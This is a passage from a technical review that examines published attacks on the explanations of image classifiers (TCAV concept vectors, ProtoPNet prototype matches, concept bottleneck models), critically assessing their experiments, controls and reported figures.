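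They also tested whether striped images altered using InceptionV1 would transfer the attack to two other networks trained on ImageNet, MobileNetV2, which is a small convolutional network, and a vision transformer, which has a very different design. In MobileNetV2 they examined the three layers where stripes were originally relevant to zebras according to the sign score. In the transformer they examined every second block from the second to the tenth.

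The magnitude score fell significantly everywhere except at block 4 of the transformer. The paper doesn't explain the exception and describes transfer overall as moderate. So an attacker doesn't need access to the analyst's network, at least for this concept and class.

However, this test covers only one pair, stripes and zebras, and has no noise control. The control matters more here than it did for InceptionV1 because a pattern optimised for one network fits another less well, so more of its effect could be the general damage that noise also causes. Results for plain noise on MobileNetV2 and the transformer would show how much of the attack transfers.

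### Faceted feature visualisation

Because the attack works on the CAV, it should also affect other tools that use one. Brown and Kvinge tested faceted feature visualisation, a technique for drawing what a single neuron responds to. Ordinary feature visualisation starts from random noise and adjusts the picture until the chosen neuron responds strongly. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as boats and the legs of cats, which makes the picture hard to read. Goh and Olah (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, introduced the faceted version, which steers the picture towards one concept at a time. It looks for the picture x that maximises

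n(x) + v · (f(x) ⊙ ∇n(x))

Here n(x) is the neuron's response, v is the CAV, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The product in brackets estimates how much each entry of the activation contributes to the neuron's response. Multiplying it by v gives a higher value when those contributions lie in the direction of the concept. With a CAV for stripes, the result should be a striped picture that excites the neuron, but a faulty CAV moves the picture towards something else.

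Brown and Kvinge generated pictures for every channel in four layers of InceptionV1. A channel is a neuron that the network applies at every position in the image. They did this with no concept, two sets of unaltered striped images, noisy striped images, and attacked striped images. The attack targeted only one of the four layers. In the examples they print, the pictures made without the attack for "striped" and "dotted" look like their labels, while those made with the attack look like neither stripes nor dots.

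To measure the change they used a variant of the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares two collections of pictures. It passes both through a separate network and calculates

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where m₁ and m₂ are the mean activations of the two collections, C₁ and C₂ are their covariances, and tr adds up the entries on the diagonal. Two collections with the same mean and covariance have a distance of zero. The usual version takes its activations from a late layer. Brown and Kvinge had too few pictures for that and used an early block. The documentation of a later release of the software, *pytorch-fid 0.3.0*, warns that such scores are on a different scale and may no longer track visual quality. Their distances can therefore be compared with one another, but not with figures from other work, and they are only a rough guide to what a person would notice.

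| Pictures drawn with | Distance to first clean run | Distance to second clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered striped images, other run | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| No concept | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Striped images with Gaussian noise | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| Attacked striped images | 1.39 | 1.34 |

The attack changes the pictures far more than the usual variation between runs, as Brown and Kvinge conclude from comparing the last row with the first, but noise alone produces about 85% of the distance. The attacked pictures are also only 0.36 away from the noisy ones, not much more than the 0.26 between two clean runs. By this measure, attacking the concept images and adding noise to them have nearly the same effect on the pictures.

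The attack outperforms noise in both comparisons, by 0.18 and 0.20. The distances are given without error ranges, so it is hard to know whether the attack would still do better with other concept images. Both the noisy and the attacked pictures are further from the clean striped ones than pictures drawn without any concept (the "no concept" row). A spoiled CAV apparently steers the picture in a different direction, rather than just failing to steer it.

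These results are better evidence that faceted feature visualisation is fragile than that it is vulnerable to a clever attacker. Someone who only wanted to ruin the visualisations could add noise instead of optimising the changes, though visible noise might reveal the attack. Brown and Kvinge partly agree. They describe concept-based methods as brittle even without an attacker, and expect problems whenever the concept images differ from the training images for reasons unrelated to an attack. A targeted attack on the visualisations would have been more informative. If the altered corgi images had produced honeycombs, noise could hardly have been the cause.

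The TCAV results are less subject to this weakness, since noise had little effect at three of the four layers. The same control therefore leads to different conclusions about the two tools, even though both rely on the same CAV.

Brown and Kvinge also examined whether an analyst could spot an attacked CAV by visualizing it. Kim and colleagues had proposed using DeepDream to check that a CAV represents its concept. DeepDream adjusts an image until the image's activation aligns with the CAV. Brown and Kvinge applied it to attacked CAVs for stripes, honeycombs and scales at layers mixed3b and mixed4b. The resulting images had unnatural colors but still resembled the original concepts.

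That attack targeted a later layer, mixed4d. In the TCAV experiment, attacking the striped images at mixed4d lowered their score from 0.90 to 0.30 at mixed3b and from 0.68 to 0.18 at mixed4b. The CAV could therefore still look striped to an analyst while producing a much lower score for zebras. As in the two-dimensional example, a CAV can keep most of its original direction and still produce a different score.

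### Related tests and a repetition

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on adversarial images in 2017, but they altered only the classified images, not the concept images. With a single gradient step, they made a network classify a picture of noise and a photograph of something else as zebras. The TCAV scores for "striped" had a different distribution on these images than on real zebras. Kim and colleagues suggested that an unusual distribution of scores could be used to detect adversarial images. This method depends on the concept images being intact, because an attacker who corrupts them can also distort the scores of real zebras.

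He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, repeated Brown and Kvinge's targeted attack on GoogleNet (InceptionV1), using 50 images per concept and ten comparison sets of 50 random photographs. They altered images of "dotted" to bring their activations at the layer mixed5a closer to those of "striped", and then measured the importance of dots for zebras. The score at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96. The average over all layers rose from 0.46 to 0.75, so an attack aimed at one layer again spread to others. They used the sign score, so the attack isn't limited to the magnitude score that Brown and Kvinge reported.

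The result covers only one concept, one class and one attacked layer, and He and colleagues report no noise control. The task was also easier because dots started out almost neutral for zebras, with a score of 0.52, and Schnoor and colleagues showed that the sign score of a neutral concept changes easily. Even without an attack, He and colleagues found that dots and every other concept they tested for zebras scored high at one layer, mixed4e. Raising the score of a concept that starts near zero, with strongly negative responses, would be a harder test.

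He and colleagues ran the attack to test their own CAV, which combines the CAVs of many layers. Its score for dots rose only from 0.38 to 0.49 at the attacked layer, but its average over the layers rose from 0.37 to 0.53. The attack was designed for an ordinary CAV at one layer, and an attacker who knew about the combined version could target several layers at once.

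## Attack experiments on the classified image: moving a prototype match

A trained ProtoPNet uses no concept images, so an attacker has to change its explanation by altering something else. The easiest thing to access is often the photograph being classified. Hoffmann and colleagues altered bird photographs too slightly for a person to notice, and the network then matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach.

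### When a match counts as an explanation

The experiment tests the earlier condition that a ProtoPNet must score patches as similar exactly when people see them as similar. Hoffmann and colleagues derive this condition from how people use the explanation. The viewer sees a prototype beside its matching patch, with a similarity score, and must work out what the two images have in common. If the network scores them as similar for some other reason, the viewer could find that reason only in the activations, which people can't read. An explanation must also be credible, meaning that it fits the model's internal reasoning.

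The condition combines the claim that a high similarity score means a visible resemblance with the reverse claim, that patches which look alike get a high score. Someone who looks at a boxed match relies on the first claim, while someone who concludes from a missing match that the bird lacks a feature relies on the second. The paper tests the first claim by moving the head prototype's match to the stomach, and the second with a JPEG compression experiment.

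Read literally, the condition is too strict. One strange pair of patches would violate it, and ordinary deep networks are generally vulnerable to adversarial examples, so hardly any classifier built on one could meet it. The condition also treats similarity as yes-or-no, although the network's scores and human judgments are both matters of degree, and people disagree with each other. Hoffmann and colleagues concede that their attack's result is "not overly surprising", and they urge caution without disputing that prototypes are generally useful.

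The condition is also too weak in one respect, because the network and the viewer could agree that two heads are alike while the network relies on color and the viewer on shape. *This looks like what?* lists this as an open problem, since a similarity score does not show which visual property produced the match.

A looser standard, for everyday use, is how often the patches closest to a prototype show the same thing. One such measure, purity, is the share of a prototype's ten closest patches that show the same labeled part of the bird. In a comparison in *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026), ProtoPNet has a purity of 0.46 on test images and PIP-Net has 0.93. *PIP-Net* (2023), which introduced the latter network, concludes from its prototypes' correlation with labeled parts that it closes the "semantic gap" between latent space and pixels. But purity depends heavily on the design,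 and a version of PIP-Net with a coarser 7 × 7 grid and a mostly frozen network reaches only 0.34. In *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*, Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues still see a gap between human and machine in current prototype networks.

ProtoPNet therefore falls well short of the condition on ordinary photographs, even without an attacker. But an average over ordinary photographs is weak evidence about an image that someone has prepared. If the person supplying the image has an interest in the explanation, the strict condition is a fair test, at least for images within a small perturbation budget of a real photograph. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) goes further and treats adversarial perturbations in general as a failure of interpretability, because they make the model's internal representations diverge from human perception. That view suits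 ProtoPNet better than most classifiers, since its explanations are claims that one thing looks like another.

### How the attack moves a match

The attacker starts with a correctly classified test photograph and picks one of its strongest prototypes, such as a head prototype that matches the bird's head. Let S be the cells of the activation grid where this prototype's similarity is highest, and let T be the cells where the attacker wants the match to appear. PGD then searches for the pixel changes that maximise

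L = (average similarity over T) − (average similarity over S)

Maximising L raises the similarity at the wrong place and lowers it at the right one. Hoffmann and colleagues ran the search for 40 steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and changed only the patches relevant to these two similarities.

L contains no term for the class, but the prediction can survive because the network keeps only the highest similarity for each prototype. A small example from Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, makes this concrete. A network with a grid of four cells and five prototypes distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins:

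| | Emperor beak | Emperor neck patch | Black back, white belly | Royal beak | Royal crests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cell 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cell 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Maximum | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

Only the last row goes into the class scores. With weights of 10, 10, 7, 0 and 0, the emperor penguin scores 47. With weights of 0, 0, 5, 10 and 15, the royal penguin scores 115 and wins. Swapping cells 1 and 4 moves the royal beak to the opposite corner of the picture, but every maximum stays the same, and so do both class scores. Soria and colleagues formally define a ProtoPNet explanation using only prototypes and the strengths of their matches. The definition leaves out the location of each match, although that is the first thing a viewer sees.

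Soria and colleagues use the example to make the opposite point, that one explanation can fit two classes. If the maxima are 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2, the royal beak is still the strongest match, with the same score of 8, but the prediction is now emperor penguin, by 137 to 115. A viewer who sees only the top match would get the explanation "it has a royal beak" for both birds. So even a match that everyone agrees is correct may not account for the prediction.

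In a real photograph, the attack does more than swap two cells, because the model compares the altered activations with all 2,000 prototypes. When the head changes, other head prototypes of the correct species may no longer match it, and prototypes of other species may now match the belly. The predicted class stays the same if these side effects are smaller than its lead over the other classes.

### A worked example with distances

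Moving a match can even strengthen the prediction, as the similarity formula shows. One example is a single head prototype, with the formula's small constant again set to 0.0001.

| | Distance at head | Similarity at head | Distance at belly | Similarity at belly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.05 | 3.04 | 1 | 0.69 |
| After the attack | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.02 | 3.93 |

Before the attack, the prototype matches the head with a score of 3.04. Afterwards, it matches the belly with a score of 3.93. The attacker's objective L rises from −2.35 to 2.83. If the prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species, the evidence for that species increases by about 0.9. A viewer who checks only the scores would conclude that the network has recognised the head more clearly than before.

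To move the match without weakening the class, the attacker has to bring the belly very close to the prototype. At a distance of 0.05, the evidence for the species would stay the same. At 0.1, the similarity would be 2.40, so the match would still move to the belly, but the species would lose about 0.6 points.

### How often the attack works

Hoffmann and colleagues trained three ProtoPNets on CUB-200-2011, with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 as the convolutional base networks. The models correctly classified 75.75%, 79.58% and 76.39% of test images respectively, so they were not unusually poor. In the printed examples, the explanations look plausible before the attack. Afterwards, the box sits on a part of the bird that does not resemble the prototype, but the similarity score is high. The researchers regard a score of 4 or more as very high. The examples show that the attack can work,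 but they are a selection of successful cases.

Hoffmann and colleagues report success rates for the two ResNets in an appendix. For each network, they drew 200 test images at random from those it classified correctly and attacked each of the five prototypes with the highest similarity. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of the images for ResNet-18 and 93.0% for ResNet-34. Adversarial training lowers these rates but also reduces accuracy.

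An image counted as a success if the attack worked for any one of its five prototypes, so the success rate for a single prototype could be much lower. If the five attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a rate of 65% per prototype would produce 99.5%, and 41% would produce 93.0%. The attempts on one image are probably not independent, so these figures are only illustrations. The rate per prototype matters for an attacker who needs to move one specific match, such as the only prototype that shows a diagnostic feature.

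The count also included moves to any patch other than the original, even a neighboring one that might still lie on the head. An attack succeeded as soon as the similarity at the target exceeded the similarity at the original patch, so it could succeed by weakening the original match without producing a strong match anywhere else. The rates are good evidence that matches are easy to dislodge, but they do not measure the share of birds on which an attacker can make a head prototype strongly match the stomach.

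It is less clear whether the predicted class stayed the same in these counts. For the main experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues evaluate only images that the network classifies correctly before and after the attack, and a footnote adds that the network still classified all the altered images correctly. The appendix requires a correct prediction before the attack but defines success by comparing only the two similarities. It refers to the main experiment for the absence of misclassification and describes no new check.

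A change of 8/255 is enough to alter the predicted class. In the same appendix, an ordinary attack on the prediction with the same budget reduces the accuracy of both networks to zero in ten steps. The rates of 99.5% and 93.0% are therefore best read as how often this attack moved a match at all, and as upper limits on how often it did so without changing the class. An attacker could add a penalty to L for losing the correct class, but the appendix does not test that version.

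A related attack on a bird sound network did not always preserve the predicted class. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025), the attacker tried to make a recording's activations resemble a randomly chosen prototype, and classification performance fell substantially. This goal is more disruptive than moving a match that the class already relies on.

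### The spatial misalignment benchmark

The head-on-stomach attack changes the pixels at both places, but an attacker may not need to touch the matching region, because of how the software draws the box. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) describes how ProtoPNet stretches the grid of similarities over the photograph, which treats each cell as if it depended only on the pixels beneath it. But every convolutional layer combines information from neighboring positions, so after many layers a cell may depend on a large part of the photograph. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) argues that existing prototype-based networks locate their prototypes in the entire image, even though their heat maps highlight small regions.

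Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023; conference version 2024) built a test of this dependence in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each photograph, they take the prototype with the strongest match and draw the smallest rectangle that contains the top 10% of its enlarged similarity map. They then use PGD to try to lower the prototype's highest similarity by changing only pixels outside the rectangle. If the rectangle contained everything that produced the match, these changes would not lower the similarity.

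They measure the damage in four ways:

- Location change is 1 minus the overlap of the boxes before and after, where overlap means the area they share divided by the area they cover together.
- Activation change is the relative fall in the prototype's highest similarity.
- Rank change is the increase in the number of prototypes from other classes that match more strongly than this one.
- Accuracy change is the fall in classification accuracy, in percentage points.

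Location change and activation change can give conflicting results. In the worked example, if the head box and the belly box do not overlap, the location change is 100%, the highest possible. The activation change is −29% because the match got stronger, so an auditor who tracked only match strength would miss the attack.

Sacha and colleagues allow a total change of 0.4, in 40 steps of 0.01, a much larger budget than in the head-on-stomach experiment. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this equals 102/255, nearly 13 times the budget of Hoffmann's group. If the values are standardised as is usual for networks trained on ImageNet, it is roughly 23/255. Either way, the alteration may be visible, so the benchmark is better suited to measuring how much a match depends on its surroundings than what an attacker could do unnoticed.

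Sacha and colleagues tested ProtoPNet and three related networks on the bird photographs. TesNet measures similarity by projecting activations onto the prototype vectors, ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes, and ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree. All figures are averages over three training runs, and all networks use ResNet-34 except the one in the last row.

| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after |
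|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% → 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% → 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% → 70.4% |
| ProtoPNet with VGG-16 | 17.9% | 7.0% | 1.2 | 71.0% → 64.9% |

For two boxes of the same size that differ only by a sideways shift, a location change of 24% corresponds to a shift of only about 14% of their width. The 24% is an average, so it could combine boxes that barely move with boxes that move across the picture. The search is designed only to weaken the match, so any movement of the box is a side effect. An attack optimized to move the box might move it further.

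The 23.7% fall in activation is more striking. It lowers a match of 3.04 to 2.32, which in the similarity formula means that the distance to the prototype roughly doubles, from 0.05 to 0.11. The pixels in the box are unchanged. On average, more than 13 prototypes from other species then match the photograph better than the one that originally ranked first.

The size of a cell's receptive field, the area of the image on which the cell depends, may explain this. Sacha and colleagues attribute the better results of ProtoPNet with VGG-16 to its smaller receptive field. Training can also reduce the dependence. When they covered random parts of the training images, the activation change of the ResNet-34 version fell to 5.0%.

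Sacha and colleagues removed the special terms from TesNet's training objective and got similar results, so they suspect that its low activation change comes from its similarity measure. Part of the difference from ProtoPNet could come from scale, because ProtoPNet's logarithm turns a small movement near the prototype into a large change in score. But scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because TesNet also does better on rank change, which does not depend on the scale of the score.

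The benchmark does not keep the predicted class fixed. ProtoPNet's accuracy falls by 8.2 percentage points and ProtoTree's by 12.1, so in some cases the prediction changed along with the explanation. Those cases still show that a box can omit pixels that matter, but they are not explanation attacks in the usual sense.

### ProtoQuant on the benchmark

Janusz and colleagues designed ProtoQuant partly to make prototypes more stable. They leave a pretrained network unchanged and learn a fixed list of prototype vectors, called a codebook, that represents the activations the network typically produces. For each cell, the network computes the cosine similarity to every vector in the codebook and converts these similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. It then keeps only the highest probability for each prototype across all cells, which discards the location of the match, as in ProtoPNet,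 and adds these values up with non-negative weights.

The experiments used ProtoQuant with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, and DeiT-Small, a vision transformer. The transformer results also include two other prototype methods, ProtoViT and InfoDisent, for comparison.

| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 11.72% | 6.80% | 0.34 | 87.92% → 86.19% |
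| ProtoQuant, DeiT-Small | 20.30% | 0.07% | 0.23 | 85.21% → 84.86% |
| ProtoViT | 21.68% | 2.92% | 1.28 | 85.40% → 82.80% |
| InfoDisent | 0.37% | 0.11% | 13.66 | 83.66% → 67.21% |

The accuracy and rank figures are a real improvement. Changing the surroundings hardly affects which class the transformer version predicts or which prototype ranks first. The reduction in activation change, which Janusz and colleagues describe as several orders of magnitude, is that large only for the transformer version and only against weaker competitors. The transformer version's activation change is about 340 times lower than ProtoPNet's and about 40 times lower than ProtoViT's, but InfoDisent's is close to it. The convolutional version's activation change is higher than TesNet's 3.4%.

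It also does slightly worse than ProtoTree, for which Sacha and colleagues originally reported an activation change of 6.5%. *ProtoQuant* lists 23.70% instead, which makes ProtoTree look worse. This appears to be a copying error, because every figure in the ProtoTree row except the location change is the same as for ProtoPNet.

The underlying networks differ as well. ProtoPNet's activation change fell from 23.7% to 7.0% when Sacha and colleagues replaced ResNet-34 with VGG-16 and kept the prototype method the same. Some of ProtoQuant's advantage over the older methods may therefore come from its use of ConvNeXt and DeiT. *This looks like what?* similarly describes measures of this kind as simplified proxies that do not generalise well to comparisons between different models.

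The transformer version's location change is the most important figure for the viewer. It is 20.30%, almost as high as ProtoPNet's, even though the strength of the top match falls by less than a tenth of a percent. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate methods of displaying a match, and they may be partly right. The box has to enclose every pixel in the top 10%, so a second area of high similarity far from the first can stretch it across the picture even if the best match stays where it was. But people see the box, not the similarity grid, and a box that changes for this reason is still an unreliable guide to where the match is.

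By contrast, InfoDisent's box and match strength barely change, but its accuracy drops by more than 16 points. For many photographs, the viewer would see nearly the same top match in nearly the same place while the network switched to a wrong species, so a stable explanation is not evidence of a stable prediction. The benchmark searches only for changes that weaken a match, so it doesn't show how ProtoQuant would respond to an attacker who tries to move one.

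## Attack experiments on the classified image: changing predicted concepts

A concept bottleneck model explains its prediction with a list of named concepts rather than a box drawn on the image, so an attacker who can alter the image tries to change which concepts appear on the list. Sinha and colleagues tested such attacks on models for digits, birds and knee X-rays, requiring that the predicted class stay the same.

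### How the list can change while the class does not

In their bird models, a concept counts as present if its raw score is positive. The class prediction uses the raw scores, so an attacker can offset one change with another. Suppose that the score for a woodpecker species is simply the sum of three concept scores:

| | Red crown | Barred back | Long bill | Species score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
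| After the attack | −0.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

The red crown disappears from the list, but the species score stays the same because the scores of the other two concepts rise. The reader doesn't notice the rise, since both concepts were already on the list. If the model passed on only yes-or-no answers, the species score would drop from 3 to 2, and the two remaining concepts couldn't make up the difference.

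To find such an image, Sinha and colleagues maximise a weighted sum:

L = α · (class term) + β · (concept term)

The class term rewards a prediction close to the original one, and the concept term rewards the desired change to the list of predicted concepts. Each step changes every pixel by 0.0001. The search stops if the class changes, if a pixel reaches the perturbation budget, or after a maximum number of steps. As printed, the procedure for two of the three attacks does not undo the step that changes the class. One step makes little difference to the concepts, but when the search stops for this reason, the final image would be misclassified. Sinha and colleagues do not report how many altered images kept their class.

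### Erasure, introduction and confounding

An erasure attack removes one chosen concept from the list of predicted concepts. An introduction attack adds concepts to the list. A confounding attack removes some concepts and adds others.

Sinha and colleagues drew 500 random test images from each dataset. They skipped images that the model misclassified and images for which it got 60% or fewer of the concepts right, so the explanations were mostly correct before the attack. Ten of the 12 concepts for the handwritten digits are the digits themselves, and the other two are straight and curved lines.

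The table shows averages over three training runs for models without any defence. The control is the same search with β set to zero, so it ignores the concepts.

| | Control, joint training | Attack, joint training | Attack, sequential training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts erased, digits | 4% | 67% | 44% |
| Concepts erased, birds | 1% | 66% | 56% |
| Concepts erased, X-rays | 0% | 62% | 54% |
| Concepts introduced, digits | 53% | 114% | 71% |
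| Concepts introduced, birds | 8% | 33% | 30% |
| Overlap after confounding, digits | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Overlap after confounding, birds | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The erasure attack targets each listed concept separately, starting from the original image each time. The 66% for birds is therefore the success rate for erasing a single concept, and it doesn't mean that two thirds of the list can be erased at once. This rate is more informative than those of Hoffmann and colleagues, who counted an image as a success if any of five prototype matches moved. The control erased almost nothing, so success depends on targeting the concept.

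The figures for introduced concepts are percentages of the number of concepts originally predicted. If the jointly trained model predicts 20 concepts for a bird, the attack adds six or seven and keeps about 18 of the original 20. On digits, it adds more concepts than the model originally predicted.

Overlap is the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. On birds, confounding keeps an average of 31% of the original concepts and adds new ones equal to 13% of the original number, so a list of 20 would keep about six and gain two or three. Most of the damage therefore comes from removing concepts. The control alone reduced the overlap on birds from 1 to 0.51, more than half of the total fall to 0.20. The attack's aim therefore explains less of this result than of the erasure result.

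An auditor should be able to detect a heavily altered list of bird concepts easily by comparing it with the labels that all birds of the predicted species share. A single erased concept is harder to spot among the model's ordinary errors. In the replication by Sinha and colleagues, the jointly trained bird model had a concept error of 13% without any attack, or about 15 of the 112 attributes per image.

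The auditor could also check the list of concepts against the photograph. Baniecki and Biecek argue that this makes a backdoor easier to discover with named concepts than with heat maps. The check is weaker for parts that are out of view, because a model trained on species-level labels may still report them.

The size of the pixel changes is unclear, because Sinha and colleagues give budgets of 0.2 for birds, 30 for digits and 10 for X-rays without units. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.2 equals 51/255, more than six times the commonly used 8/255. The erasure search runs for at most 1,000 steps of 0.0001, which could move a pixel by only 0.1, so raising the budget above 0.2 should have no effect. Yet the success rate on birds rose from 65% to 99% when the budget was raised to 0.4. The printed settings therefore cannot all be right, and the claim that people would not notice the changes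 rests on the example pictures. The experiments are good evidence that an optimised change can rewrite the list of predicted concepts, but they tell us little about how small that change can be.

Sinha and colleagues attribute the weakness to gaps in the training data, since photographs of black-winged birds can't cover every combination of size and shape. Sinha and Zhang (2025) repeat this explanation in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*. The attack results are consistent with the explanation but don't test it. Robust concept learning, a defence that adds altered images to the training data, tests it more directly.

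### The bone-spur reading

The knee X-ray model predicts its ten clinical features as continuous values, so no concept can be absent. Sinha and colleagues therefore left out the introduction attack and counted an erasure as successful if a predicted value changed by more than 2 in either direction. They believe such a change could significantly alter a diagnosis.

In their example, the reading for bone spurs on the outer side of the thigh bone becomes very high while the severity grade stays the same. A doctor who trusts the reading might prescribe expensive medicine or surgery for a problem that doesn't exist. The stable grade makes the false reading more credible because the overall result looks normal.

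The model computes the grade as a single number, and the attack penalizes any change from the original value to keep it fixed. Sinha and colleagues do not report how much the grade changed, so it is less certain than the stated constraint suggests that the attacks counted in the 62% success rate for X-rays preserved the prediction.

The attack could also undermine the corrections that Koh and colleagues proposed. If the radiologist notices the false bone-spur reading and resets it to the true value, the model recomputes the grade from that value and nine other readings, some of which the attack may have shifted to compensate for the false one. The accurate correction could therefore make a correct grade wrong. Sinha and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from how the offset works, as in the woodpecker example.

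They conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack than sequential training, because jointly trained concepts are more likely to pick up spurious links to the class. The digit results clearly support this. The evidence on birds is weaker, because the erasure rates of 66% and 56% have standard deviations of 7 and 4 points over only three runs, and the introduction rates hardly differ. The confounding attack on X-rays gave the opposite result, changing the readings by an average of 1.06 under sequential training and only 0.57 under joint training, so sequential training is not a reliable protection.

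### How much a fixed class restricts the attacker

In *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, Peng, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran a concept attack with and without requiring the class to stay the same. Their zero-shot classifiers predict an image's attributes and choose the class whose known attributes are most similar, so they can recognise species that were absent from training.

For one classifier, ReZSL, the mean squared error of the attributes on unseen bird species was 0.0036 before the attack. It rose to 0.0054 with the class fixed and to 0.0107 with the class free to change, so fixing the class prevented about three quarters of the added error. With the class fixed, doubling the steps from five to ten hardly increased the error, so a longer search would probably not have raised it much further. In two other classifiers, fixing the class prevented between half and two thirds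 of the added error.

These results bear directly on explanations and are less alarming than those of Sinha and colleagues, probably in part because the classifiers are designed differently. When a classifier picks the class whose attributes are most similar to the predicted ones, the predicted attributes can't change much before another class becomes a closer match. A bottleneck model learns its own weights for the concepts, which may leave more room for changes that offset each other. The measures also differ, and an average error doesn't show how many concepts would cross a threshold and disappear from a list.

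Conversely, an attacker can change the predicted class while keeping the predicted concepts the same. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) describes a version of PGD that increases the classification error but checks at each step whether a predicted concept is about to change. If so, it cancels or reverses the pixel changes responsible. Because the same concepts then appear with two different classes, they don't account for either prediction.

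Attacks that change both the concepts and the class are weaker evidence against explanations. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) examined concepts inside ordinary networks and found that attacks on the class, such as one that changed the prediction from fire truck to taxi, reordered the concepts and sometimes replaced them. The new concepts may accurately describe why the network now predicts a taxi. Sridhar's *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) manipulates concepts to change the class, so that work and its defence, SPECTRA, mainly concern predictions.

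### Geometric and semantic perturbations

A bottleneck could make the class prediction more stable even if its concepts are easy to change. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) note that earlier findings seem to conflict on whether bottlenecks improve robustness, and argue that the studies measured different things. To separate these measures, they compared a standard ResNet-50 with a bottleneck model built on the same network.

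These experiments used an image generator, which turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into a picture, instead of altering the pixels of photographs. A layer added to the generator represents named concepts, 15 of them for birds. A geometric perturbation adds noise to the latent code, which changes the picture continuously. A semantic perturbation switches some of the concepts between present and absent before the generator finishes the picture. Both can visibly change the bird, unlike the attacks of Sinha and colleagues, which are meant to leave it looking the same.

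The main measure is the share of pictures whose predicted class changes. Zhang and colleagues used only pictures on which both classifiers initially agreed, in five random subsets of 200. With random perturbations, the bottleneck model's predictions on birds changed slightly more often in every test. Small latent noise changed 31.4% of its predictions, compared with 27.1% of the standard network's, and switching five concepts changed 80.1%, compared with 77.7%. Only the difference for five switched concepts remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Some of the changes from switching five concepts may not be errors, because a bird with five different attributes may look like another species.

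Zhang and colleagues found that bottlenecks help against one kind of perturbation and hurt against the other. They used an optimised attack, a variant of PGD, on either the latent code or the generator's concept values. The table shows the share of bird pictures that kept their original class.

| What the attack changes | Budget | Standard network | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
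| Latent code | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| Concept values | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |
| Concept values | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |

The bottleneck model withstood the geometric attack better but the semantic attack worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck filters out some irrelevant variation but gives an attacker a more direct way to influence the predicted class. The evidence that the bottleneck helps against the geometric attack is stronger than the evidence that it hurts against the semantic one. At the larger budget, the bottleneck model did only three percentage points worse under the semantic attack, or six pictures if the sample was again 200, and the paper reports no error ranges.

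The pattern also depends on the underlying network. Zhang and colleagues added ten similar classes to RIVAL-10, a dataset of ten everyday categories. Under random latent noise, the bottleneck made predictions more stable with ResNet-50 but less stable with DenseNet-161, another convolutional network, at every noise level. With DenseNet-161 and medium noise, 10.0% of the bottleneck model's predictions changed, compared with 6.7% of the standard network's.

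All these comparisons concern predictions. Zhang and colleagues also measured how far the bottleneck model's concept scores moved, which is closer to a test of explanations, but they did not hold the predicted class fixed. On birds, the scores moved further as more predictions changed, so the measure doesn't distinguish a misleading list of concepts from one that changed along with the prediction.

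The results on the original RIVAL-10 come closer to separating changes in concepts from changes in class. Under the strongest latent noise, an average of 8.4 of the generator's 18 concepts changed, while only 0.02% of the bottleneck model's predictions did. Many concepts could therefore differ while the predicted class stayed the same. However, the count covers the generator's concepts, not the ones the classifier shows its reader, and some of the changes may be real changes in the image that a good explanation should include.

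## Replaced prototypes, and whether people notice a wrong match

An attacker who can edit the model can change the pictures that explain all of its predictions, instead of having to alter each image separately to move a match or rewrite a list of concepts. Baniecki and Biecek replaced the prototypes of a bird species classifier with patches from photographs of cars, and the network still recognised most of the birds.

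### Classifying birds with car prototypes

The attack targets the prototype-based vision transformer ProtoViT and exploits its projection step, which normally takes the prototypes from training photographs of the same species. Baniecki and Biecek first trained the network on CUB-200-2011 in the usual way. They then passed photographs from Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, through the network and overwrote every prototype:

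p ← the activation of the car patches with the highest similarity to p

The new prototypes differ from the old ones, so the class scores become less accurate. To correct this, Baniecki and Biecek fine-tuned the model for ten epochs, which lets the last layer learn weights for the new prototypes.

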